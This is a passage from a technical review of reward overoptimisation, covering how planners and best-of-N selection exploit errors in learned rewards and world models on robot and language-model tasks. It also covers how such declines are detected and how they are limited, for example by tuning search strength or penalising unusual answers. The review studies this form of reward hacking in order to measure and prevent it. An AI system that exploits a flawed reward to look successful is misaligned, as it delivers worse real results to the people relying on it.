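The sweep rules out a collapse like the one on Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, but it could have missed a small decline. Each of SAILOR's success rates comes from 150 attempts, 50 with each of three training seeds. If the true rate is 80% and the attempts are independent, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A drop of less than about nine points could therefore be indistinguishable from noise.

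The sweep also strengthened the search less than the eightfold increase in samples suggests. Suppose the learned return rises steadily in one direction and the elites are weighted equally. Keeping the best 32 of 256 residuals moves the mean by 1.65 standard deviations in the first round and shrinks the noise along that direction to 43% of its width. Over six rounds, the plan moves about 2.9 of the original standard deviations. Keeping the best 32 of 2,048 moves the mean by 2.5 standard deviations in the first round, but the noise then shrinks faster, so the total is about 3.7, only 30% further. If the planner instead kept the best eighth of each batch, the total would stay at 2.9 and the sweep would hardly have tested a harder search. The paper does not specify whether the planner kept a fixed number of samples or a fixed fraction.

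Jain and colleagues did not lower the temperature, add rounds or widen the noise, so SAILOR's behaviour under the kind of change that Bakshi and Bose made is unknown. They also did not repeat the sweep with a perfect scorer. A flat curve could mean that the learned score remains accurate for the plans that a larger batch finds. It could also mean that the search had already settled on much the same plan at 256 samples, or that no eight-step correction could fix the remaining failures.

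### Why success may have held up

Several features of SAILOR could explain the result, and no experiment has separated them.

Retraining the reward probably matters most. If the planner finds a state that the reward overrates, the robot tries to go there. If it arrives, the state joins the robot's data, and the next update lowers the state's score. New data corrects the world model in a similar way, because wrong predictions are soon compared with real outcomes. Bakshi and Bose's main experiments lacked this feedback, and adding labels for the planner's own trajectories improved their results. However, retraining can miss errors in states that the world model predicts but the robot never reaches, because those states don't enter the data.

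Local search may also help, since small corrections to a competent plan tend to stay near states that the demonstrations cover. It is not enough by itself, because Bakshi and Bose's planner also searched around a plan from a copied policy and still got worse. SAILOR's base policy, however, keeps learning from the planner, so the search should have less to correct over time.

The critic penalty protects against errors where the five critic networks disagree. All five learn from the same reward, so if that reward overrates a state, they are likely to agree on an inflated value and the penalty will be small. SAILOR has only one reward network, and the planner applies no similar penalty to that network's predictions.

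The temperature stayed at 0.5 throughout the sweep, which may have limited the distance moved, although SAILOR's elites and repeated rounds weaken that limit.

Jain and colleagues tested three parts of the training procedure by removing each one: the initial practice with the base policy, the use of demonstrations in training the world model, and the copying of the planner's choices. Each removal lowered success. But they measured success only at the normal sample count, so these tests don't show which parts prevent a decline as the count grows. Repeating the sample sweep with a reward frozen early in training would test the retraining explanation directly.

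### A policy that overtook its planner

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to physical robots. Its system, MPAIL2, learns from camera and sensor recordings of demonstrations, without the actions. Like SAILOR, it trains a reward to distinguish the expert's data from the robot's. Its planner draws 512 seven-action plans in each of five rounds and keeps the 64 highest-scoring ones. About 5% of the plans come from a learned policy, and the rest are random variations on the current plan.

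In under 40 minutes of training, the robot learned to pick up a block and place it past a line. It succeeded in 82% of trials at its best checkpoint, compared with 16% for a version trained and run without the planner. On a harder task, placing a mug on a plate, the success rates were 55% and 4%.

Han and colleagues then isolated the planner's contribution on a simulated block-pushing task. They ran saved versions of the full system twice each, once with the planner and once with the learned policy alone. The table gives success rates averaged over five training seeds, with 50 episodes per seed.

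| Training iteration | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner | 48% | 70% | 41% | 36% | 34% |
| Policy alone | 22% | 36% | 34% | 58% | 63% |

The planner led the policy by about 30 points early in training, in all five seeds. By the end, the policy led by a similar margin, but in only four of the five seeds and with large differences between them, so the reversal is less certain than the early lead. The policy learns from data that the planner collects, which helps explain how it could catch up, but not why success with the planner fell by half after iteration 200.

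Han and colleagues scored each executed plan with the planner's learned objective. Early in training, while the reward was changing quickly, the planner's output scored close to the best plan it had sampled, and the policy lagged. Later, the policy caught up while the planner's averaged output drifted away from its best sample. Because the reward's agreement with the true return on a fixed set of 30 episodes did not fall, they attribute the reversal to the planner's search rather than a worse reward.

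The drift is a real weakness of averaging, but the check on the reward is too coarse to show that a planner can rely on it, because a planner has to rank plans that differ only slightly, not whole episodes. They also found a rank correlation of only 0.27 between the reward and the true return among episodes collected late in training. On a real robot, untrained reward networks could correlate strongly with the block's final position, though with a random sign, because almost any function of the camera image reflects where the block is. A strong correlation over whole episodes is therefore weak evidence that a reward can guide a planner.

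The world model adds its own errors. On a real block-pushing run, the error in predicted reward grew from 7% of the reward's normal variation within an episode when predicting one step ahead to 43% when predicting seven. In a second run, the learned returns varied so widely that the planner put nearly all the weight on one plan, even at a temperature of 2, four times SAILOR's. The planner was therefore close to best-of-N in each round.

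### When the critic is the weak part

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) found that search can harm performance even when the world model is accurate. The agents receive the task's true reward during training and learn to predict it, so human judgement plays no part. The critic is still a learned estimate, and it provides most of each plan's score because the planner looks only three steps ahead.

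TD-MPC2 and MR.Q both learn to predict what their actions will do. TD-MPC2 normally chooses actions with a planner called MPPI, while MR.Q uses its predictions only to train its networks and chooses actions with a policy. Adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q lowered MR.Q's return on 16 of 17 tasks. The same planner helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, but hurt it on four of the five Gym tasks.

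Prediction accuracy did not explain the difference. On a task where a simulated humanoid must stand, the error in predicted return was 4 points for MR.Q and 41 for TD-MPC2, but search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Comparing errors in return is imperfect because an agent that earns very little return also has little to mispredict, but the two methods had similar errors in predicted next states.

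Chang and colleagues trace the problem to how the critic learns. After the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$, training moves the critic towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy. Without search, an overrated action soon corrects itself: the policy chooses it, the robot tries it, and the disappointing result enters the data. With search, the planner chooses the actions. The policy's favourite action $\pi(s')$ may then never be tried, so its inflated value survives and spreads to earlier states through the formula. Letting the planner choose the action in the formula would remove the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for each of the 256 examples in every training batch.

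Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten critics and uses the lowest estimate, both in the training formula and when scoring plans. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of ten falls $1.54\sigma$ below the true value on average, compared with $0.56\sigma$ for the lowest of two. Taking the lowest therefore reduces the estimates most for states on which the critics disagree, much as SAILOR's penalty does. The table shows average scores, relative to an older method called TD3 for Gym and in thousands of points for the others.

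| | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On the humanoid tasks, MRS.Q clearly beats MR.Q without search. On the Gym tasks it recovers most of the performance lost to search, and on DeepMind Control it stays slightly below MR.Q without search. MRS.Q also includes a few smaller changes, but reducing its ten critics to two lowers the Gym score by 0.63, so the extra critics account for most of the recovery there. Scoring plans by the average estimate instead of the lowest, while still training on the lowest, lowers the Gym score by 0.33, so pessimism helps during search as well as during training.

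Search can also fail when the learned components have no errors. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one action out of ten leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. With 1,000 random plans and a perfect scorer, the planner has a 63% chance of finding a plan that stays on the chain for three steps. For ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million. More samples can only raise these chances, and drawing some plans from a learned policy, as TD-MPC2 and MPAIL2 do, can also help.

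*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis, also addresses errors in the world model. Its planner predicts each plan's outcome with several dynamics networks, switching to the critic's estimate after different numbers of steps, and averages the results. Averaging reduces how much a plan gains from an error that only one network makes. When refreshing its training data, the system also subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the networks. A moderate penalty helped a simulated humanoid walk and had mixed effects on a reaching task, while larger penalties made a simulated dog run worse.

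### Wider search towards a goal image

Some planners use an image of the goal instead of a learned reward. They encode the image as a latent state and score each plan by how close its predicted final state is to that state. The encoder and the world model are learned, so search can still exploit their errors. But the distance is smallest when the predicted outcome matches the goal, whereas a learned reward may be highest for a state that nobody wants. Gains from wider search with a goal image are therefore weak evidence that wider search would also help with a learned reward.

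Zhang and Li (2026) tested two such world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* Their planner refits to elites over several rounds, like SAILOR's, then executes the elites' average. A small search used 5 rounds of 64 plans (320 in total), and a large one used 30 rounds of 300 (9,000 in total). On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, a single plan from JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with the small search and 67.4% with the large one.

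They also executed every plan in the final round from the same starting state. PointMaze, the other task in the table, requires moving a ball through a maze. Each row covers 144 episodes with JEPA-WM and no replanning.

| Task and search | At least one final plan succeeds | Best-scoring plan succeeds | Random final plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
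| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

After the large search, the best-scoring plan did no better than a random one from the final round. The score had still helped in earlier rounds by guiding the search towards plans that mostly succeed. By the last round, the remaining plans were alike and the score no longer distinguished the better ones. Bakshi and Bose's preference rewards had a similar weakness on close pairs.

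To find the source of the ranking errors, Zhang and Li replaced each predicted final state with the state the robot actually reached. They measured regret, which is 0 if the score always picks the best plan in the final round and 1 if it does no better than chance. On PointMaze, using the actual outcome cut JEPA-WM's regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from the world model's predictions. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the distance itself ranked plans poorly. They also trained a scorer for each task to replace the distance. Both scorers ranked a fixed set of plans better, but neither raised the success rate.

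Many failures in these systems come from not finding a good plan rather than choosing a bad one that scores well. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, kept the models, scores and number of plans fixed and changed only how the planner draws its proposals. The standard planner draws every action independently, so neighbouring actions often cancel out. Their planner draws one action and holds it for five steps, the number the world models process at a time. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 74 of the original failures (about 55%) were avoidable without a better model.

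Holding actions made results worse when the planner executed its single best-scoring plan instead of an average. The table gives median distances to the goal over 24 Push-T episodes.

| Plan executed | Actions | Successes | Predicted distance | Actual distance | Moves outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best | Independent | 17 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0% |
| Average of the best | Held | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
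| Single best | Independent | 11 | 0.123 | 0.278 | 5.6% |
| Single best | Held | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

In the last row, the actual distance is four times the predicted one. The planner had found large movements unlike those in the training data, and the world model wrongly predicted that they would end near the goal. Averaging seems to keep plans within the range of the training data, a benefit that must be weighed against the drift that Han and colleagues observed. The two planners also used different search algorithms, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

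Wider search does not always help, even with a goal image. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller search budgets that matched the full search on 16 combinations of model and task. They chose each budget on one set of episodes and tested it on 100 others. The chosen budgets averaged 30% of the full search. Success was higher than with the full search in eight cases, equal in four and lower in four, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

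The clear exception was the INTACT model on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target. It succeeded in all 100 episodes with 3.3% of the full budget, but in only 85 with the full budget. INTACT starts its search from actions suggested by a trained network, and 3.3% of the budget allows a single round of refinement. Further rounds may have moved the plan away from suggestions that were already good, towards plans that looked better only in the world model.

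## How a plateau or a decline is detected

Searching harder almost always finds higher scores under the learned reward, so only measurements of the true reward can reveal a decline. These measurements take a lot of work, because someone has to run the robot or check the answers at every search strength. With too few trials, a real decline looks the same as a plateau.

### Designing the sweep

A sound test varies either the sample count or the temperature and keeps the base policy, noise width, number of rounds and planning horizon fixed. Sample counts that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, cover the distance moved (√KL) much more evenly than equal steps do. Equal steps would put most of the sample counts between 256 and 1,024, where √KL only rises from 2.13 to 2.44. In a temperature sweep, the weakest setting weights all samples equally, which Bakshi and Bose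 achieve by setting $\lambda$ to a million. The same temperature can produce different search strengths on different tasks, so it is better to plot true reward against the distance moved than against temperature.

The plot also needs a no-search baseline, which can be either the average of the plans with equal weights or the copied policy alone. On HalfCheetah, hard search did better than the equal-weight average but worse than the copied policy. The equal-weight average shows whether the scores help at all, but the copied policy is the better baseline for deciding whether to use the planner.

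Comparing the learned reward with the perfect scorer shows how much of a decline the learned reward causes. On the HalfCheetah, drawer and plate tasks, Bakshi and Bose found a gap between the two from the gentlest search onward, and it reached 590 to 720 points under hard search. For maths answers, the perfect scorer's accuracy is easy to compute because it is the share of batches with at least one correct answer. On a physical robot, nobody knows the true return of the plans it did not execute, so this comparison needs a simulator.

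Even a careful sweep over sample counts can detect a decline only in whatever the researchers use as the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their gold-reward experiments.

### Many sample counts from one pool

With a language model, there is no need to generate new answers for every sample count. Researchers can generate one large pool of $M$ answers per problem, score and check each answer once, and work out what best-of-N would have chosen from random batches of any size. Yano and colleagues did this by simulation, but the average over all possible batches also has an exact formula. Order the answers from lowest to highest score, and let $y_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Answer $j$ wins when the other $N-1$ answers in the batch all come from the $j-1$ below it, so the estimated accuracy is

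$$\hat S_N = \sum_{j=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; y_j .$$

For example, a pool might contain six answers that are, from highest score to lowest, wrong, right, right, right, wrong and wrong. The formula then gives an accuracy of 50% for one sample, 60% for two, 50% for three, 33% for four and zero for six.

The estimate gets less reliable as $N$ approaches the pool size $M$, because a few top answers carry most of the weight. It is about as precise as an average of $(2M-N)/N$ equally weighted answers. With a pool of 10,000, that is 77 answers per problem at $N = 256$, nine at 2,048 and between one and two at 8,192. Averaging over many problems makes the estimate more reliable, and resampling the problems gives a fair margin of error. Simulating more batches doesn't help, because they all come from the same pool. The curve will look smooth even where the estimate is unreliable,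 because neighbouring points share most of their data.

This shortcut works only when selection happens once, at the end. A robot's choice changes the state it chooses from next, and a beam search's choice changes which partial solutions it continues, so both need a separate run for every setting.

### How many trials a decline needs

If a robot succeeds in 80% of 150 independent trials, the standard error of its success rate is

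$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 150} = 0.033,$$

or 3.3 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large, which at the 95% level gives the nine-point threshold for SAILOR's sweep. A test of this size would still miss a true nine-point drop more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80%, the drop must be about 14 points. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% with the same reliability takes about 1,100 trials per setting. A collapse needs far fewer. When the drawer opened in 20 of 20 runs under gentle search and in none of 20 under hard search, no larger test was necessary.

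Trials that share a trained network are not fully independent. Suppose 150 trials are split among three training seeds, and differences between seeds account for 5% of the variance in outcomes. The trials then provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones, and the standard error of the success rate is 6.1 points. Much of this extra error cancels in comparisons between sample counts if the same three networks are tested at every count.

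Using the same start states at every setting helps in a similar way. Suppose that, in 150 trials, going from 256 to 2,048 samples turns ten successes into failures and two failures into successes. The success rate drops by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance if the two sets of trials are treated as unrelated. But if the extra samples made no difference, the 12 changed outcomes would split at least as unevenly as ten to two, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. Using the same start states helps less if the planner's randomness changes many outcomes from run to run.

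Picking the highest point of a curve creates the opposite error. With ten settings that all have a true success rate of 80%, and 150 trials each, the best observed rate will be about 85% on average. The curve then seems to peak and fall by about five points, even though the true rate is constant. One remedy is to find the peak with half the trials and measure the decline with the other half.

### Reading a flat curve

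A flat curve can have several causes, and most of them say little about whether the learned reward is reliable.

| Why the true reward stays flat | How to check |
|---|---|
| The proposals contain nothing better | The perfect scorer's curve is flat too |
| A fixed temperature limits the search | The distance moved stops growing with N, and a lower temperature changes the result |
| Gains on some tasks cancel losses on others | Separate curves for each task or query go in different directions |
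| The range is too short | A larger N or a lower temperature brings a rise or a fall |
| There are too few trials | The margin of error includes a decline large enough to matter |
| The learned reward is robust | The distance keeps growing, no task declines, and the top-scoring candidates are no worse than those just below them |

The last explanation is credible only after the others have been ruled out, which Jain and colleagues did not do for SAILOR's flat curve.

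A short range of sample counts is especially misleading because, in Yano and colleagues' analysis, different features of the scores determine the curve's shape at small and large counts. A rise from one sample to 16 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen at 2,000.

Searching for individual tasks that decline can also mislead, because some tasks will appear to decline by chance. Suppose 100 tasks each have a true success rate of 50% at every setting and get 20 trials per setting. About 13 of them will appear to drop by 20 points or more between two given settings. New trials on those tasks would show whether the drops are real.

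### When gains and losses cancel

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, examined cancellation query by query. They had a language model write up to 30 candidate texts in a particular user's style, and a reward model chose one. The true reward was the word overlap with what the user had actually written. For scholarly paper titles, a reward model trained on all users' data did no better than a random choice.

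The correlation between learned and true reward among a query's candidates helps explain this. It was negative on 46% of queries, so the reward model tended to score the worse titles higher there. A correlation estimated from 30 candidates is noisy, so some would be negative by chance, but only about 10% would be if every query had a true correlation of 0.24, the average that Zhang and He report per user.

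Zhang and He also trained a separate reward model for each user. On product reviews, these models had a slightly higher average per-user correlation than the shared model (0.43 against 0.40), but they chose worse reviews. Zhang and He attribute this to "user-level collapse", since for 25% of users the correlation was below 0.1 and the scores were nearly constant. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average of 0.43 already includes those users. A correlation that pools a user's queries also rises when the scores reflect which queries are easy, which doesn't help the model choose between two answers to the same query.

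Their formula predicts the whole best-of-N curve from the share of collapsed users $\alpha$, the share of queries with negative correlation $\beta$, and the average correlations $\bar\rho_+$ and $\bar\rho_-$ on the positive and negative queries:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; (1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\bar\rho_+ - \beta\,|\bar\rho_-|\big]\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

The formula's average relative error was between 1.7% and 4.4% for the three kinds of reward model tested. But it cannot predict a point where the curve changes direction. Everything before the square root is a constant, so the predicted curve can only rise, stay flat or fall throughout. Measuring the correlations requires reference texts, so this is a test to run on past data before deployment.

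### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

The usual test of a learned reward is its accuracy on labelled pairs kept out of training. Bakshi and Bose compared this accuracy with the on-proposal correlation, which they measured on the planner's 256 plans at states along the copied policy's episodes. The drawer reward trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but an on-proposal correlation of only 0.07. The hopper reward looked much worse on its labelled data, where its single-step correlation with the true reward was 0.08, but its on-proposal correlation was 0.66.

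A learned reward can have high accuracy but a low on-proposal correlation. Suppose the average true return varies between situations with a standard deviation of 3, while the returns of plans from the same situation vary with a standard deviation of 1. A reward that predicts each situation's average return, but not the differences between its plans, would order 90% of random pairs correctly. But a planner only compares plans from its current situation, and the same reward would order those no better than chance.

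A learned reward can also rank plans better than single steps, because errors shared by every plan from the same state don't affect how those plans rank, and errors that vary randomly from step to step partly average out over a 20-step plan. This may be why the hopper reward ranked plans so much better than single steps, though Bakshi and Bose did not test this explanation.

The on-proposal correlation predicted the effect of gentle search well. In eleven of thirteen settings, the initial slope it implied was within 6% of the measured one. It is less informative about hard search, which leads the robot to different states. In every setting where hard search exploited the reward, except HalfCheetah, the reward ranked plans less well at the states hard search visited than at those the copied policy visited. A correlation measured only along the copied policy's path is therefore likely to overstate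 how well the reward ranks plans during hard search.

### Checks with few or no true rewards

Without access to true returns, a person can compare pairs of the planner's own proposals. If $c$ is the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the same order as the person, and the returns are roughly normally distributed, the on-proposal correlation is approximately

$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big).$$

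Agreement on 62 of 100 pairs gives an estimated correlation of 0.37, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.63. A hundred comparisons can therefore identify a good reward but not a nearly useless one. The drawer reward's correlation of 0.07 corresponds to agreement on 52% of pairs, and it would take about 1,900 pairs to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing that from guessing.

Ties are another difficulty, because the planner's proposals look so alike. Both people in Bakshi and Bose's test called about 70% of pairs ties. The remaining pairs are easier to judge, so agreement on them overstates the reward's quality. Suppose a person picks a winner in 30 of 100 pairs and the reward agrees on 24 of them. The formula gives a correlation of 0.81, but the true figure is closer to 0.5 if the person called a tie whenever the difference seemed smaller than some threshold.

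A person's random mistakes make the estimate too low, which is the safer error. Mistakes shared with the learned reward can make it too high. For small labelling errors, this happens once the covariance between the person's errors and the learned reward's errors exceeds about half the variance of the person's errors. The comparisons should therefore come from someone who did not label the training data.

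Training several reward networks and measuring how much they disagree requires no new labels, but it misses errors the networks share. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five networks underestimated the spread of the real errors by a factor of up to 2.8. If disagreement captures only the errors that differ between networks, a factor of 2.8 means 87% of the error variance was shared.

A fall in the total learned reward over an episode as the planner searches harder can also indicate a problem. A rise does not rule one out, as the drawer task with synthetic labels showed.

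Statistics of the sampled answers can predict which language models will gain from best-of-N before anyone scores the answers. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2027), Luyang Zhang and Jingyan Li drew 64 answers to each of 200 problems from 56 combinations of model, training method and subject. Their predictor used four statistics, such as how varied the answers to a typical problem were, and its ranking of the gains correlated at 0.90 with the measured ranking. On 50 of the combinations, the average variety of the answers alone gave a correlation of 0.889, compared with 0.890 for the predictor.

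The predictor was fitted to gains measured with one reward model, and it ranked the gains from a second almost as well, with a correlation of 0.85. This is useful for deciding where to allocate computation, but it also suggests that the predictor's four statistics mainly measure how much selection can gain. None of them uses the reward model's scores, so they cannot show that a particular reward model has started to choose badly. An earlier version with 18 statistics also failed on programming tasks when Zhang and Li left them all out of its training data, with a correlation of −0.56.

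### Do reward-model benchmarks predict overoptimisation?

Public benchmark scores would be the easiest warning to obtain if they predicted how a reward model behaves under search. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven other tests. This is strong evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model for small searches, but every search used 16 samples, so the result doesn't show whether the score predicts the turnover point.

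Benchmarks of this kind rarely test the very top of the score range. In the earlier example where the top 1% of answers are all wrong, those answers make up about 2% of the wrong ones. A question with three randomly chosen wrong answers would include at least one of them about 6% of the time, and a question with nine about 16% of the time, whereas best-of-256 selects one in 92% of batches.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested directly whether benchmarks predict overoptimisation. They drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 maths problems and scored them with 14 reward models, which took more than 500,000 evaluations per reward model. They fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the results and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

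$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is √KL, $f$ is the curve for the true reward, $g$ is the curve for the reward model, and $k$ is the largest distance tested. They then measured how well 16 benchmark designs predicted $\gamma$. The table gives the share of variance explained ($r^2$) for four designs, with correctness as the true reward and two different language models writing the answers.

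| What the reward model has to rank | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| A human solution above a wrong one from GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A machine-written solution above one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| A machine-written solution above nine wrong answers from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three right answers above three wrong ones, all from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

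The maths section of the original RewardBench uses the first design. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can do well by recognising the style without checking the maths. The better designs remove this stylistic clue and require several comparisons per problem. Wen and colleagues similarly concluded in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that, for a fixed labelling budget, more answers per prompt are more useful than more prompts. They also found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in overoptimisation.

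The figures of 0.94 are probably a little too high, since they are the best of 16 designs tested on only 14 reward models. The measure $\gamma$ also doesn't separate a plateau from a decline, because it grows whenever the two curves move apart. Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible. The designs that matched it most closely were worse at predicting how well a language model would perform after training on the reward, with an $r^2$ of about 0.74 compared with 0.83 for another design.

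Results for other benchmarks vary widely. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users, the new benchmark's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-N ranking, while the rankings from two older benchmarks had correlations of 0.09. These figures are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked. With six models, any correlation below about 0.89 could be due to chance.

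Malik and colleagues included both weak and strong reward models, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts, all of which scored between 73% and 76% accuracy on one benchmark. Within that narrow range, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of language models trained on them, while a score that also checked the explanations had a correlation of 0.95. That result concerns training, and no one has shown that checking explanations predicts the number of samples beyond which a search's results get worse.

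## Ways to keep the gains of search

If performance declines as the number of samples grows, an engineer can search less, choose differently among the same candidates, or improve the learned reward. Searching less can at best recover the peak performance reached with fewer samples. The other two can in principle raise that peak.

### Tuning the strength of the search

The simplest remedy is to draw only as many samples as help. Khalaf and colleagues find that number with a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both learned and true scores, replaces each learned score with its percentile $u$, and solves

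$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$. The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with $N$, so the solution marks a turning point. In the earlier example where the top 1% of answers are all wrong, it lies between 9 and 10 samples. The chosen answer is then correct 81% of the time, compared with 8% at 256 samples.

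HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-N for a batch of fixed size. In the same example, picking the top answer out of 2,048 almost never succeeds, while soft best-of-N at its best temperature succeeds about 81% of the time. This recovers nearly all of the loss but does no better than drawing only ten samples, which takes far less compute.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the learned reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the learned reward rose. Even when only the top 5% of answers were misleading, tuned soft best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onward. With their trained reward models, tuning reached the highest true reward on each curve. When search lowered the true reward from the first step, the best setting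 was not to search.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$, and keeps the best. Its output distribution is close to the tilted distribution that soft best-of-N approaches as the number of samples grows. If scores are uniformly distributed and the two distributions have the same average score, their KL divergences from the proposal distribution differ by at most 0.007. The engineer tunes only $\mu$, instead of a sample count and a temperature.

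HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the curve of true reward has at most one turning point, but this cannot hold for every reward model. Suppose an answer is correct only if its score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th. The success rate is then 9% with one sample, 71% with 24, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. The equation HedgeTune solves has two solutions in this case, and one of them is the bottom of the dip. Plotting the whole curve from the scored pool avoids mistaking the dip for the peak and needs no extra data.

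Softer selection has helped only a little on robots. Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidate actions and ran each of 60 task cases ten times. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every kind of verifier error.

### Stopping early without labels

A single tuned $N$ is a compromise, because the best number differs from one problem to the next. Yano and colleagues choose it separately for each problem, using only the scores. As answers arrive, their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling when three conditions hold:

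- at least 32 answers have arrived;
- the lower group has the larger spread;
- the turnover formula, applied to the two fitted groups, gives a number no larger than the count so far.

The detailed results are for RAMO, the reward model that was hacked particularly often. On the problems with hacking, early stopping was more accurate than best-of-N with the full budget and used far fewer samples. On the other problems it did not improve accuracy, as expected, because when accuracy rises with more samples, stopping early can only lower it.

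The rule has the same weaknesses as the formula. In the earlier example with normal scores, it would stop long after accuracy had peaked, though well before the worst of the decline.

The two fitted groups also may not correspond to correct and incorrect answers. If a language model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 28% of batches of 32 answers contain a correct one. In the other batches, both groups consist of wrong answers, so the estimated turnover is meaningless. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment is a proxy and add a safeguard, though they found that wrong assignments were rare with the reward models they used.

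### Penalising unusual answers

Regularised best-of-N keeps the full batch and subtracts a penalty from each score before choosing the answer with the highest result. Ichihara and colleagues compared penalties for answers that are improbable under the language model, for answers that differ in meaning from the rest of the batch, and for short answers. They drew 128 answers per prompt and tested three sets of prompts and five learned rewards. They used a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters to judge how often each method's choice beat that of plain best-of-N.

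The probability penalty never won more than half of the comparisons, and in one case it won only 14%. Language models tend to give short answers higher probabilities, so this penalty partly selects for brevity. The similarity penalty won between 49% and 62%, and the length penalty between 50% and 55%. For each, 13 of the 15 results were within three points of 50%.

The similarity penalty helped most with two learned rewards that were nearly useless for judging harmlessness. Their rank correlations with the judge were 0.09 and 0.14. With the weaker one, a randomly chosen answer beat best-of-N 53% of the time. Picking the answer most similar to the others, without using the reward, beat it 57% of the time, and adding the reward raised this to 62%. The penalty gave no improvement with the most accurate of the five rewards.

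*From Curiosity to Caution* objects that the computation needed for the similarity penalty grows with the square of the batch size. This growth is avoidable with the cosine distance that Ichihara and colleagues used, because an answer's average similarity to the batch equals the dot product of its unit-length embedding and the average of all such embeddings, so a single pass over the batch is enough.

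*From Curiosity to Caution* instead penalises answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. It trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The predictor does this poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error serves as a measure of novelty:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

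$T$ gives the reward model's features, $P$ gives the predictor's guess, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answer a second time.

| Accuracy with 512 samples | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

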